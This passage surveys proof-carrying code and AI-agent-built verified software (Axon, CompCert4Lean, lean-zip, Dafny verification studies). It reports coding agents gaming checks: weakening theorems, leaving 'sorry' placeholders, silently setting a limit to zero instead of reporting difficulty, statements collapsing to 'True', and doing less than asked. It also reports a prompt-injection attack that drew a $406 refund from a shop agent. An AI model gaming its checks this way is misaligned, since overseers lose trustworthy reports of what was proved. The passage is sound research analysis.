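*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) likewise concludes that, for software in general, an independent checker's guarantee is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. These conclusions assume that the checker works and that the policy covers what the receiver cares about.

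### Producing the proofs

Finding a proof can be very hard, and no program can find one in every case. Loops were the main obstacle in 1996. When Necula and Lee proved a 39-instruction checksum routine safe, they had to write its loop invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

Their first reply was that the sender does this work once, before delivery, and can use any tool and as much human help as needed. The sender can also add a run-time check, such as line 1 of the array program, wherever a proof is too difficult. Necula doubted that proving finished programs would scale and expected more from compilers that produce a proof as they translate. Neither of them could have relied on language models, which now write many such proofs.

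The other worry was proof size, which can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if the program has many branches in a row. The packet filters were too small to show whether this would happen in practice. A later project, ExoBPF, attached proofs to programs for the Linux kernel and ended after the proofs turned out to be very large, according to Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*.

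### Trusting the condition generator

The receiver has to trust the program that computes verification conditions. If it omitted the requirement readable(k) for a read, the condition for the array program would be "true" with or without line 1. The receiver would then accept unsafe reads, because "true" always has a valid proof. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that one commercial system's verification-condition generator was 23,000 lines of C. Proving such a program correct would have been daunting.

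Appel's group at Princeton removed the generator. In their foundational version, the policy defines in logic what each machine instruction does, and an instruction that would break the policy has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. The sender has to prove this directly from a few axioms of logic and arithmetic. The generator's rules for reads and jumps still help in finding the proof, but the sender now has to prove them as lemmas, so a mistake in one can't lead the receiver to accept an unsafe program.

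Defining a large part of the Sparc processor's instruction set took roughly 1,600 lines of logic, far less to trust than 23,000 lines of C. This shifted work to the proofs. By 2001 the group had written about 30,000 lines of them and still couldn't handle data structures that a program changes after creating them. The project's web page, Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, gives 2010 as the date of the paper that combined the pieces. The receiver still trusts the proof checker, the definition of the processor and the policy.

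### Safe programs that do the wrong thing

A packet filter that rejects every packet obeys Necula and Lee's policy. So does one that accepts the wrong ones.

The C versions of the largest-number program show that an incorrect program can be easier to prove safe than a correct one. The correct version reads `list[0]` before its loop starts, so nobody can prove it safe unless the precondition rules out an empty list. The faulty version starts with `best = 0`, so it gives the wrong answer for lists of negative numbers. But it reads elements only inside the loop, so it is safe for every list, including an empty one.

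Necula and Lee's framework allows a postcondition, a requirement on the program's result, although theirs was "true", which any result satisfies. A receiver who wants the program to return the largest number can add that requirement to the policy, but somebody then has to state it fully. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that defects survived proof in AI-written security software because nobody had specified the relevant property. Even without a requirement on the result, the guarantee is valuable for a kernel, because a useless filter harms only the application that installed it.

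### Proofs in the Linux kernel

eBPF, Linux's successor to the BSD Packet Filter, lets users load small programs into the kernel. The kernel first analyses each program and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. The analysis is fast but crude, so it rejects many safe programs.

Cai and colleagues give an example with an 800-byte buffer. A program writes u bytes at the start of the buffer and then up to 800 − u bytes after them. The second write can't go past byte 800, since u + (800 − u) = 800. But the kernel tracks the two lengths separately and records only that each is between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

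Sun's *bpf*, a set of changes to Linux proposed in November 2025, would use proofs for these cases. When its analysis fails, the kernel sends the condition it couldn't prove to an ordinary program outside the kernel. A solver there looks for a proof, and the kernel checks it. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for solvers of this kind. The proof for the buffer example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. With proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of the 512 previously rejected programs that Sun tested. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

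Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker. It accepted the conclusions of some kinds of proof step without checking them. The researchers forged proofs that would have let unsafe programs into the kernel. A receiver can safely run code from a sender it doesn't trust only if its checker is sound, and this one had serious undetected mistakes in only 5,000 lines.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with proofs that it is sound, doesn't misuse memory and finishes in time proportional to its input. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write both the proofs and the checker, which ends up as C code in the kernel. Lean checked every proof, so the researchers didn't have to rely on either model for correctness. Keel accepted every genuine proof in a set of 1,891 that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected, and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. But the kernel's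 analysis still computes the conditions, so it is part of Keel's trusted base, as the condition generator was in 1996.

Writing the policy is also harder than it was for packet filters, because it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call, and those functions keep changing. Fink (2026) treats writing the policy as a central open problem in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, a conference proposal for a system that sends loop invariants along with the program.

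### Checking code against a request in English

A kernel's developers can write a formal policy because they know what would harm the kernel, but someone who asks a model for a program usually has only a request in English. Systems such as *P³* (2026) accept a model's code only with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification, and somebody has to write that specification from the request.

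Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, addresses this step with the Formal Context Protocol, which delivers AI-written work with a report of what has a proof and what doesn't. Shashank names proof-carrying code as the inspiration for the report. The protocol separates two questions. Conformance is whether the code satisfies a formal version of a requirement, which software can often decide. Fidelity is whether the formal version means what the request meant, which no software can decide. For code, the protocol works roughly as follows:

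1. A model splits the request into separate requirements, each with an exact quotation.
2. Two further models each translate the requirements into formal properties. They see neither the code nor each other's work.
3. Ordinary software compares the two translations and searches for requirements that contradict each other. This can happen before any code exists.
4. The software runs the code on a large set of inputs chosen from the request. Where it can translate the code into logic, it also asks a solver for a proof that covers every input.
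5. The report lists the requirements that hold, those that fail, with an input that shows the failure, and questions for the person who made the request.

In one test, a shop's checkout function had to offer free shipping from $50 and guarantee that adding items never lowers the total. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, and adding a one-cent item lowers the total to $50. The protocol found this pair of orders in about a minute or less, before any model had written code. Three Claude models then wrote the function. All three detected the conflict but resolved it in different ways, and each model's code passed the tests that model had written, which numbered 745 in one case.

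Shashank compared the protocol with the common practice of accepting work that passes checks written by the same kind of model:

| Test | Broken requirements | Accepted by the models' own checks | Certified by the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hardware designs | 244 | 56 | 0 |
| Ten coding tasks | 33 | 33 | 3 |

The second row looks worse for the models than it is. Shashank planted a contradiction in every coding task, so every program had to break some rule, and the 33 out of 33 result doesn't measure how often models' tests miss faults in ordinary work. The hardware result is more informative. Only 44 of 98 formal translations matched the intended meaning, which explains how a proof could certify a broken design. In all 45 cases where the two translations of a hardware requirement disagreed, at least one was wrong.

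Agreement was less reliable. All three false certificates came from a gift-card program with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on large payments. Read literally, the request allowed a payment of $495.01, even though the bonus would then push the balance over the limit. Both translators and all three programming models counted the bonus towards the limit and rejected the payment, so no disagreement exposed the error. Proofs for every input would have confirmed the same misreading. Shashank later added a translator that must choose an interpretation the others didn't. This removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones.

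The protocol is generally cautious. It certified 9 of 27 combinations of requirement and program for the checkout function, and none for a program that limits how often customers can make requests. People have to settle the rest by answering questions, and Shashank didn't measure how long that takes. The models were all Claude models, which may share more misreadings than models from different companies.

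The protocol also requires trusting much more than Necula and Lee's kernel did. It relies on large solvers instead of a five-page checker, although a second solver confirmed all 1,528 of the first solver's proofs about code. Its policy comes from models, whereas the kernel's designers wrote theirs.

One of Shashank's tests is closer to the original idea, because it treats a model as an untrusted sender. An AI agent handled returns for an online shop, and a short program decided which of its proposed actions to carry out. The solver checked the rules against anything the model could propose, including whatever an attacker had planted in its input. With 91 lines of Python guarding the tools, eight of the nine rules that software could check held for every possible proposal, and the ninth failed because the request contradicted itself. Without the guard, every rule depended on the model behaving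 well, and the first attack the solver found was a $406 refund in the opening turn.

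## Axon, a verified compiler written by a coding agent

A compiler can require each of its own optimizations to come with evidence that software can check, as Necula and Lee's kernel requires of packet filters. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT and the National University of Singapore, describes Axon, a compiler that does this. Claude Code wrote all 38,188 lines of Axon in 34 days under Rinard's supervision.

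Axon is written in Lean, so the same files contain the compiler and the proofs about it. Almost 31,000 of its lines state and prove theorems. Rinard didn't read any code that the proofs or the certificate checks covered, and he credits this for much of the project's speed.

The compiler translates a small language modelled on Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. Programs can use numbers, one-dimensional arrays, loops and conditions, but they can't define their own procedures. On 24 standard numerical benchmarks, Axon's optimized programs ran on average more than five times as fast as its unoptimized ones. The optimized programs took about 2.2 times as long as programs from GNU's Fortran compiler at its second optimization level.

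### Proofs for translation, certificates for optimization

Axon first breaks the source program's nested expressions into a list of simple instructions. Several optimization passes rewrite this list, and a code generator turns the result into assembly. Claude Code proved that the initial translation and the code generator are correct for every program, as CompCert's developers did for most of their passes.

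The optimization passes have no such proof. Each pass outputs a new version of the program and a certificate, which a checker uses to confirm that the new version does only what the old one could do. If the checker rejects the certificate, Axon continues with the old version. Claude Code proved that the checker never accepts a wrong optimization, so nobody has to trust the passes.

This approach dates from the late 1990s. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking a compiler's output after each run instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. Rinard (1999), in *Credible Compilers*, had the compiler also supply a proof, which leaves the checker less to work out. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, showed that an unverified compiler with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. The method can even work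 with an ordinary compiler. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) cites researchers who checked GCC's binary of the seL4 operating-system kernel against the kernel's 9,500 lines of C.

Rinard used certificates for the optimizations because optimizations change often, and every change to a proved one means repairing its proof. Claude Code once suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and wrote the change within minutes. Rinard could use it immediately without any new proof, and some programs ran up to 1.85 times as fast.

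To measure the difference in effort, Rinard had Claude Code write three optimizations both ways, in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026). The table shows how long the agent worked on each version:

| Optimization | With certificates | With a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 min | 5 h 58 min |
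| Also remove assignments that nothing reads | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min |

The times with certificates leave out the work of extending the checker and its proof when the checker was too limited. Including that work reduces the gap from roughly tenfold to about fourfold. Certificates also slow every compilation, because the checker has to run each time. Axon took 103 seconds to compile the largest benchmark with optimization and about one second without it.

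### What a certificate contains

Consider a loop that adds 5 to `s` on each pass. The original program sets a temporary variable `t` to 5 every time, and the optimizer moves that assignment in front of the loop:

```
   Original                 Optimized
1  if i >= n, go to 6       t = 5
2  t = 5                    if i >= n, go to 6
3  s = s + t                s = s + t
4  i = i + 1                i = i + 1
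5  go to 1                  go to 2
6  stop                     stop
```

A follow-up paper from July, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026), describes the contents of a certificate. Besides a list of the variables and their types, it has three main parts:

- Facts about one program. In the optimized program, `t` is 5 on lines 2 to 5.
- Facts that relate the two programs. Line 3 of the optimized program corresponds to line 2 of the original, and `s`, `i` and `n` have the same values at those two points.
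- Matching steps. For every step of the optimized program, the certificate gives the steps of the original that correspond to it. Setting `t` in front of the loop corresponds to no steps at all. The optimized line 3 corresponds to lines 2 and 3 of the original.

The checker confirms each step with algebra. On lines 2 and 3, the original program sets `t` to 5 and adds it to `s`, which gives `s + 5`. The optimized program computes `s + t`, which is also `s + 5` because `t` is 5 there. The two programs had the same `s` before, so they have the same `s` afterwards. The checker does this once per step, whatever the value of `n`, so the result holds for every run.

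The checker tests 31 conditions. One is that the optimized program can't divide by zero where the original wouldn't have, and another is that it can't read or write outside an array unless the original would have.

### A wrong optimization that did no harm

An early version of this optimization relied on a false assumption. It took for granted that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. The assumption holds in the example above but fails for a loop with this body:

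```
t = 5
s = s + t
t = 7
s = s + t
```

Each pass should add 12 to `s`, but a program that treated `t` as 5 throughout would add only 10. The optimizer had to state in the certificate its assumption that `t` is 5 on the last line. When the checker worked through `t = 7`, it got 7 where the certificate had 5, and rejected the certificate. Axon then compiled the loop without this optimization, so the program was slower than it might have been but still correct.

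The optimization was therefore useful even before anyone fixed it, because it sped up loops that set each variable to only one value and the checker blocked it everywhere else. CompCert, by contrast, stops with an error when its checker rejects a register allocation.

### Three theorems

Claude Code proved three kinds of theorem about the path from the parsed source program to the assembly code.

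Under the *characterization* theorem, a compiled program can do only four things: stop normally, stop with a division-by-zero error, stop with an array-bounds error, or run forever. Under the *refinement* theorems, whichever of these the compiled program does, the source program could do too. If it stops normally, every variable and array the programmer declared has the same final value as in the source. This is the same kind of guarantee as CompCert's Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S). Without the characterization theorem, a compiled program could do something else, such as get stuck halfway, and the refinement theorems wouldn't apply.

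Like CompCert's theorem, both of these would hold for a compiler that rejected every program. The *totality* theorem rules this out by guaranteeing that Axon always produces assembly code if the source program passes some basic checks, such as that its types match and it declares no variable twice. This is another reason to prove the basic translation instead of certifying it, since a checker might reject a translation and Axon would then have no earlier version to use.

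The theorems depend on two definitions that Claude Code also wrote. About 200 lines define what source programs mean, and about 500 define what each ARM instruction does. About 1,230 more lines, which read the source text and print the assembly code, have no proof. Rinard scanned these parts and judged them "broadly plausibly correct", but did not audit them rigorously.

Rinard acknowledges one inaccuracy in the definitions. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once, but Axon's definitions round after each operation. On the three-digit computer from earlier, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. A compiled program could therefore give a result that the source doesn't allow, even though the theorem is valid.

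### What tests, certificates and proofs each caught

Testing caught obvious mistakes early. The code for computing remainders overwrote a number it still needed, and the code for checking array bounds left its answer in the wrong place, so the program acted on whatever value was in the place it read. A proof attempt would eventually have exposed both mistakes, but with more work.

A third bug involved x18, a processor register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. Axon's register allocator was using it anyway, and a test program gave a different answer from a reference version. A proof based on Claude Code's machine model could easily have missed the bug, because the model describes the processor, on which x18 works like any other register. Axon now checks that no program uses x18 or two other reserved registers.

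The proofs caught rarer bugs. Axon generated no code when a program copied a decimal number from memory to a variable in a register. It could also fail to assign a place to a variable that appeared only in a true-or-false expression. In both cases, the proof of the code generator failed until Claude Code fixed the bug.

Besides the loop bug, the certificate checks exposed mistakes in the certificates themselves. One pass correctly removed an assignment whose value was never read, but its certificate wrongly recorded the variable as having that value.

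Claude Code usually had certificates working much sooner than proofs, and it added features well before it proved the theorems about them. Rinard writes that the project "spent most of its time unverified". Anyone using Axon during those weeks would have had the tests and certificates but no complete theorem.

### What the agent did when a proof was hard

When a proof was difficult, Claude Code often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, with an explanation of why this was acceptable. Some of the theorems were false as stated, and adding a check elsewhere in the compiler solved the problem. In other cases, Claude Code completed the proof once Rinard insisted.

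In the companion study, the agent simplified the optimizations as well. When asked to remove unreachable instructions, it first replaced them with halt instructions to avoid reasoning about how the remaining code moved. An early version of the pass that removes unused assignments handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. These versions were correct, but they did less than Rinard had asked for, and removing the restrictions took many sessions.

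Lean warns about a `sorry` but accepts a weakened theorem like any other. A supervisor can skip the proofs, but not the statements.

### Testing the parts without proofs

For the July follow-up, Rinard had Claude Code build a system that tests Axon and repairs what it finds. One set of tests covered the assembly printer and the machine model, the 500 lines that define what ARM instructions do. Each test had four steps:

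1. Generate a random sequence of 6 to 32 assembly instructions.
2. Work out the result with the machine model.
3. Print the same sequence as text, assemble it and run it on a real Mac.
4. Compare the final contents of the registers.

In the first half hour, 6,760 of 8,200 programs, or 82%, exposed a defect. An agent needed only five repairs to fix everything these tests and its own follow-up checks had turned up:

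| Instructions | What was wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a constant | Large negative constants produced text that wouldn't assemble | Printer |
| Bitwise "and" and "exclusive or" with a constant | The text always used the same register, whichever one the program named | Printer |
| Shift by more than 63 places | The model gave a different answer from the processor, or crashed | Model |
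| Set a register from a condition, or branch if it isn't zero | The text again used a fixed register | Printer |
| Compare decimal numbers | The model reversed the order of negative numbers, so −1 counted as less than −2 | Both |

After the repairs, another 4,600 random programs exposed nothing.

Random tests are hard to use for repairs unless someone can repeat them. The test script generated the programs in batches and saved each batch's seed with any defect it found. The repair agent used the seed to recreate the batch and confirm that the repaired version passed. It then tested the repair on a batch generated from a new seed, in case the repair worked only for the programs that had exposed the defect. The seed was enough to recreate a batch because the test generator is an ordinary program. Rinard cautions that running the agent again could produce different repairs.

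None of these defects contradicts Axon's theorems, which cover assembly programs as the model runs them. If the printer names the wrong register, the text describes a different program from the one the theorem covers. If the model orders negative numbers wrongly, the theorem holds for a processor that orders them the same way. In either case, a user could get a wrong answer on a Mac. CompCert's missing 16-bit limit was an error of the same kind.

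The 82% comes from tests on sequences of random instructions, so it does not measure how often Axon compiled source programs wrongly. One defect in a common instruction could affect most of the sequences. Axon had already run all 24 benchmarks correctly, possibly because its code generator rarely produced the affected instructions with the values or registers that triggered the defects. But those benchmarks had guided the whole project, so passing them was weak evidence about other programs.

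To test Axon's parser, a script printed random programs as source text and had the parser read them back. All 13.77 million failed on the first line, because the script wrote a separate declaration for each variable and the parser accepted only one declaration. After four small repairs, another 18 million programs passed.

Rinard also wanted to know whether Claude Code had fitted the compiler to the benchmarks, as coding agents sometimes do with tests. The small number of repairs suggests that it hadn't, since a compiler built only to pass 24 programs would probably have needed far more extensive changes to handle random ones.

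### Certificates that the checker rejected

Another set of tests compiled random source programs and looked for rejected certificates. A rejection can't lead to a wrong program, but it usually means that Axon has discarded a useful optimization. In 4,800 programs, the tests found 27 different combinations of an optimization pass and a reason for rejection, which the agent eliminated with 13 repairs. Seven of the repairs were to the checker, which had been rejecting valid certificates. Each time the agent changed the checker, it also had to update the proof about it.

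One rejection came from a serious error in the register allocator. If the program stored a value that nothing read later, the allocator let that value share a register with any other variable. Storing it could then overwrite a value the program still needed, as happened in this case. With an unchecked allocator, Axon would have produced wrong programs without any warning.

The tests ran in half-hour rounds. Three rounds in a row found nothing new, but the next found another rejection. Rinard stopped only after eight clean rounds. Two further campaigns, which altered the random programs in other ways, found one more problem in total.

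### A proof that nobody can regenerate

Other researchers had already used Claude Code to prove part of an existing compiler correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a February project on CertiRocq, then called CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. In about 96 hours, Claude Code wrote a 7,783-line proof about a pass that gives every intermediate result a name. It adapted a proof that human experts had taken several months to write for a similar pass. Paraskevopoulou guided the work and reviewed the proofs, whereas Rinard did not read Axon's proofs.

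Here too, the agent weakened a theorem. The original plan covered programs that never stop. The usual technique gives the source program a limited number of steps and shows that if it runs out, the compiled program also runs out under a limit at least as large. The technique fails here because this pass can shorten a program, such as from three steps to two. Claude Code removed the requirement on the size of the compiled program's limit and set that limit to zero, instead of reporting the difficulty. The change was discovered during the proof of a later theorem. The finished result covers only programs that stop.

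Paraskevopoulou notes that nobody can exactly reproduce the process that generated the proof. But the proof and its history are public, and anyone can recheck the proof with Rocq.

### Anthropic's C compiler, tested but not proved

Also in February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a much larger compiler that has no proof of correctness. Sixteen copies of Claude, working in parallel for two weeks, wrote its 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most test suites. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with optimization turned off.

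Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on tests to keep the agents on track. Because the Linux kernel either works or doesn't, all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

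Random programs soon exposed bugs that the test suites had missed. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr (2026) cites an early trial in which the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar generator, YARPGen. Regehr had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix 11 bugs. Overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each generator then found none. By the formula for repeated runs, a bug that affected one program in 67,000 would have had a 95% chance of appearing in each run.

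That estimate covers only the kind of C the tools generate, and Regehr expects more bugs elsewhere. Both tools generate valid programs, for instance, so they can't test how a compiler handles invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* reports that this compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as programs that do arithmetic on whole data structures.

Axon's theorems cover every program in its language, which is much smaller than C. Anthropic's compiler handles most of C but has no correctness theorem. By November, agents had produced a compiler that handles most of C and has such a theorem. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Rinard, describe how one expert directed many agents that translated CompCert and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.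 An agent then spent 24 hours improving the compiler while keeping the correctness theorem in place, and the test programs ran 11.7% faster than when compiled with the original CompCert.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Before they started on those proofs, an audit found that 1,091 of the theorem statements had become simply `True`. The files had compiled without errors, and Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of each statement.

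## What AI-written proofs leave unproved

A theorem that has turned into `True` is easier for an auditor to spot than a sensible theorem that covers less than its readers assume. AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a compression library, in early 2026. Its main theorem is valid and useful, but a tester still crashed the library in one weekend.

### The round-trip theorem

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that a huge number of programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, had Claude write it with very little guidance. According to de Moura, Claude began with a readable Lean program, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about this program, and started on a faster version that it would have to prove equivalent to the first. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*,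 counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged changes in two months.

The main theorem is about a round trip. For any data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

So anyone who compresses such data with lean-zip and then decompresses it gets back exactly what they started with.

The size limit comes from Claude's proof and has nothing to do with compression. De Moura explains that the proof needed some bound on the work involved, and that Claude picked one large enough to finish it. In a later version, described in slides from Lean, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

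The theorem leaves out several things that a user might take for granted:

- Compression might not make the data any smaller. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem.
- Other programs might not be able to read the result. Two functions that each reversed the order of the bytes would also satisfy the theorem, but their files would be useless to any other zlib program. Passing zlib's tests is some evidence that lean-zip's files are compatible.
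- Decompression might do anything at all with a file that lean-zip didn't compress, such as a damaged or malicious one.
- Either function might take a very long time or use a great deal of memory.

lean-zip has other theorems, for instance about checksums, which may narrow some of these gaps. None of them covers the archive parser, the part that opens a ZIP file and finds the compressed data inside.

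### De Moura's case for reading the theorem instead of the code

De Moura argues that proofs can do the job of code review, and do it better. Reviewers already miss a lot. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review. AI writes code much faster than people can read it, and some people have stopped trying. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts a model's changes without reading them, except in code he really cares about.

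De Moura doesn't think more testing would solve this. Tests can share a wrong assumption with the code, and a model can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. An attacker who studies the tests can plant a bug that they miss. A proof leaves an attacker no untested case to exploit. Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software, but models have greatly reduced that work.

People would still have to read the theorem, which can be far shorter than the code. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes writing a simple three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asking a model for an optimized version and a proof that the two always give the same result. The model wrote 70 lines, which someone who understands the original three doesn't need to read. The same approach would work for the largest-number program. Sorting the list and taking the last item is slow but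 obviously right, and a model could prove a faster program equivalent to it.

This is persuasive when someone can state everything that matters, but that is hard to do. De Moura imagines encryption code that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the running time could work out the key. He points out that a proof that the running time never depends on the key would catch this. But someone has to think of asking for that proof, because a theorem about the encrypted output would hold for the leaky code too.

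De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". This is true once the theorem is fixed, but agents that write their own theorems can weaken them, as Claude Code repeatedly did in Axon. Even de Moura's slides are slightly imprecise about what lean-zip's theorem covers. An early one describes the code as proved correct "for every possible input", but the theorem, shown much later in the talk, limits the input to 1 GiB.

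### A hundred million attempts to break it

In April 2026, a blogger had a Claude agent attack lean-zip and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early after learning that the code had a proof.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the archive parser. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory faults, such as reads past the end of an array, in lean-zip's own code.

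That is an excellent result for a compression library, but it is probably due largely to Lean itself. Lean prevents ordinary programs from reading or writing outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved theorems about them. The archive parser's code also had no memory faults, even though it had no theorems.

The agent did find two bugs, each of which it could trigger with a 156-byte ZIP file that misstated its contents. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each item, and lean-zip's parser used that number without checking it.

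The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on for jobs such as reserving memory. The false size was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, which gives

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, the runtime calculated a size of 23 bytes. It reserved that much memory and then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into it, so any data past the 23rd byte overwrote other memory.

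No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug, because proofs in Lean treat an array as a mathematical object and rely on the runtime to implement it properly. The runtime is therefore part of the trusted base. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, and any program that let an outsider choose the size of a read could have been vulnerable.

The second bug was in the parser. When a file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the actual file. The blogger likens this bug to the ones Csmith found in CompCert's unproved front end.

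One extra check in the parser would have stopped both attacks. But a proof about the parser might not have led anyone to add it, because such proofs usually ignore memory use. The specification would have had to require that the parser never request more bytes than the file contains.

CC expects this pattern to continue, with attackers moving to whatever borders the proved code. That includes the runtime below it, the unproved components beside it, and the gap between the specification and what people wanted.

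### What "verified" can mean

Anyone who reads lean-zip's theorem can see most of its gaps. In many experiments, though, models write thousands of programs along with their specifications, and researchers report only how many the verifier accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number can mean very little. It checks separately whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches the request.

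They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a specification file might define a predicate, a named condition that is either true or false:

```dafny
predicate IsLargest(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}
```

Suppose a model then writes this program:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int) {
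  r := 0;
}
```

The program always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it because it has no `ensures` line, which would state what must be true of the result. `IsLargest` is defined in another file, and nothing connects the program to that definition.

Adding `ensures IsLargest(nums, r)` requires the program's result to satisfy `IsLargest`, and Dafny then rejects the program because 0 isn't the largest number in every list. But if the model also writes the specification, it might define `IsLargest` as just `r >= 0`. Dafny would accept the program again, even though it would still return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

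| Definition of `IsLargest` | `ensures` line | Does Dafny accept the program that returns 0? | Does the proof refer to the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Yes | No |
| Complete | `IsLargest(nums, r)` | No | There is no proof |
| Only `r >= 0` | `IsLargest(nums, r)` | Yes | Yes |

Vempaty and colleagues wrote a binding check to test for a connection automatically. It passes a program if at least one `ensures` line names a predicate or function from the specification file.

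The binding check was tried on a reproduction of an earlier system, in which a model writes programs in Dafny and a compiler translates the accepted ones into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed the binding check, and 94.7% had no `ensures` line. On two other sets of Python problems, Dafny accepted 92% and 97% of the programs, and between 2% and 3% of those passed the check.

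Of the HumanEval programs, 92.6% passed the tests that come with the problems. But Dafny had proved little about them except that they would finish and wouldn't make basic errors such as reading outside a list. The reason was probably the example in the prompt, which the researchers had copied from the earlier system. It had no `ensures` line and instead listed the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes such results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarizing the earlier system's output with an acceptance rate, but they don't blame the system for how little was proved.

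### Proofs of the wrong specification

Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects any component that fails the binding check. They used it to write programs in Rust for two sets of problems and then ran hidden tests on the programs that had a complete proof:

| Problems | Programs with a complete proof | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

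Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust, the testing software or mistakes in the tests. The study doesn't separate these causes from faulty specifications, so 11% to 15% is only a rough guide to how often the specifications were wrong.

Even when a program passes its tests, its specification may be too weak. For the 1,316 programs that had passed, VeriContest turned each specification into an executable check and ran it on known right and wrong answers. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed this and a few related checks. A reviewer can also try known answers by hand. For example, a specification of "largest" that accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 is too weak, and noticing this takes much less skill than writing a correct specification.

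The 1.9% should also be read with care, because the binding check looks only at names. It passes a program that refers to a predicate which is always true, and it fails a program whose `ensures` line spells out the full condition for the largest number instead of using the name `IsLargest`. Vempaty and colleagues therefore warn that failing the check doesn't make a proof meaningless. But only 5.3% of the accepted HumanEval programs had an `ensures` line of any kind, so even counting every such line, about 19 in 20 had no proved statement about their results. All the study's own runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and another model or prompt could give very different numbers.

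Running ordinary tests after verification would catch some of these problems. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that compiles verified Dafny programs to Python and runs the original tests on them. The system also looks for missing or trivial `ensures` lines.

### Keeping the specification out of the model's reach

Another way to prevent weak specifications is to write them first and stop the model from changing them. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) does this with 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The paper uses "vericoding" to mean writing code and a proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in English.

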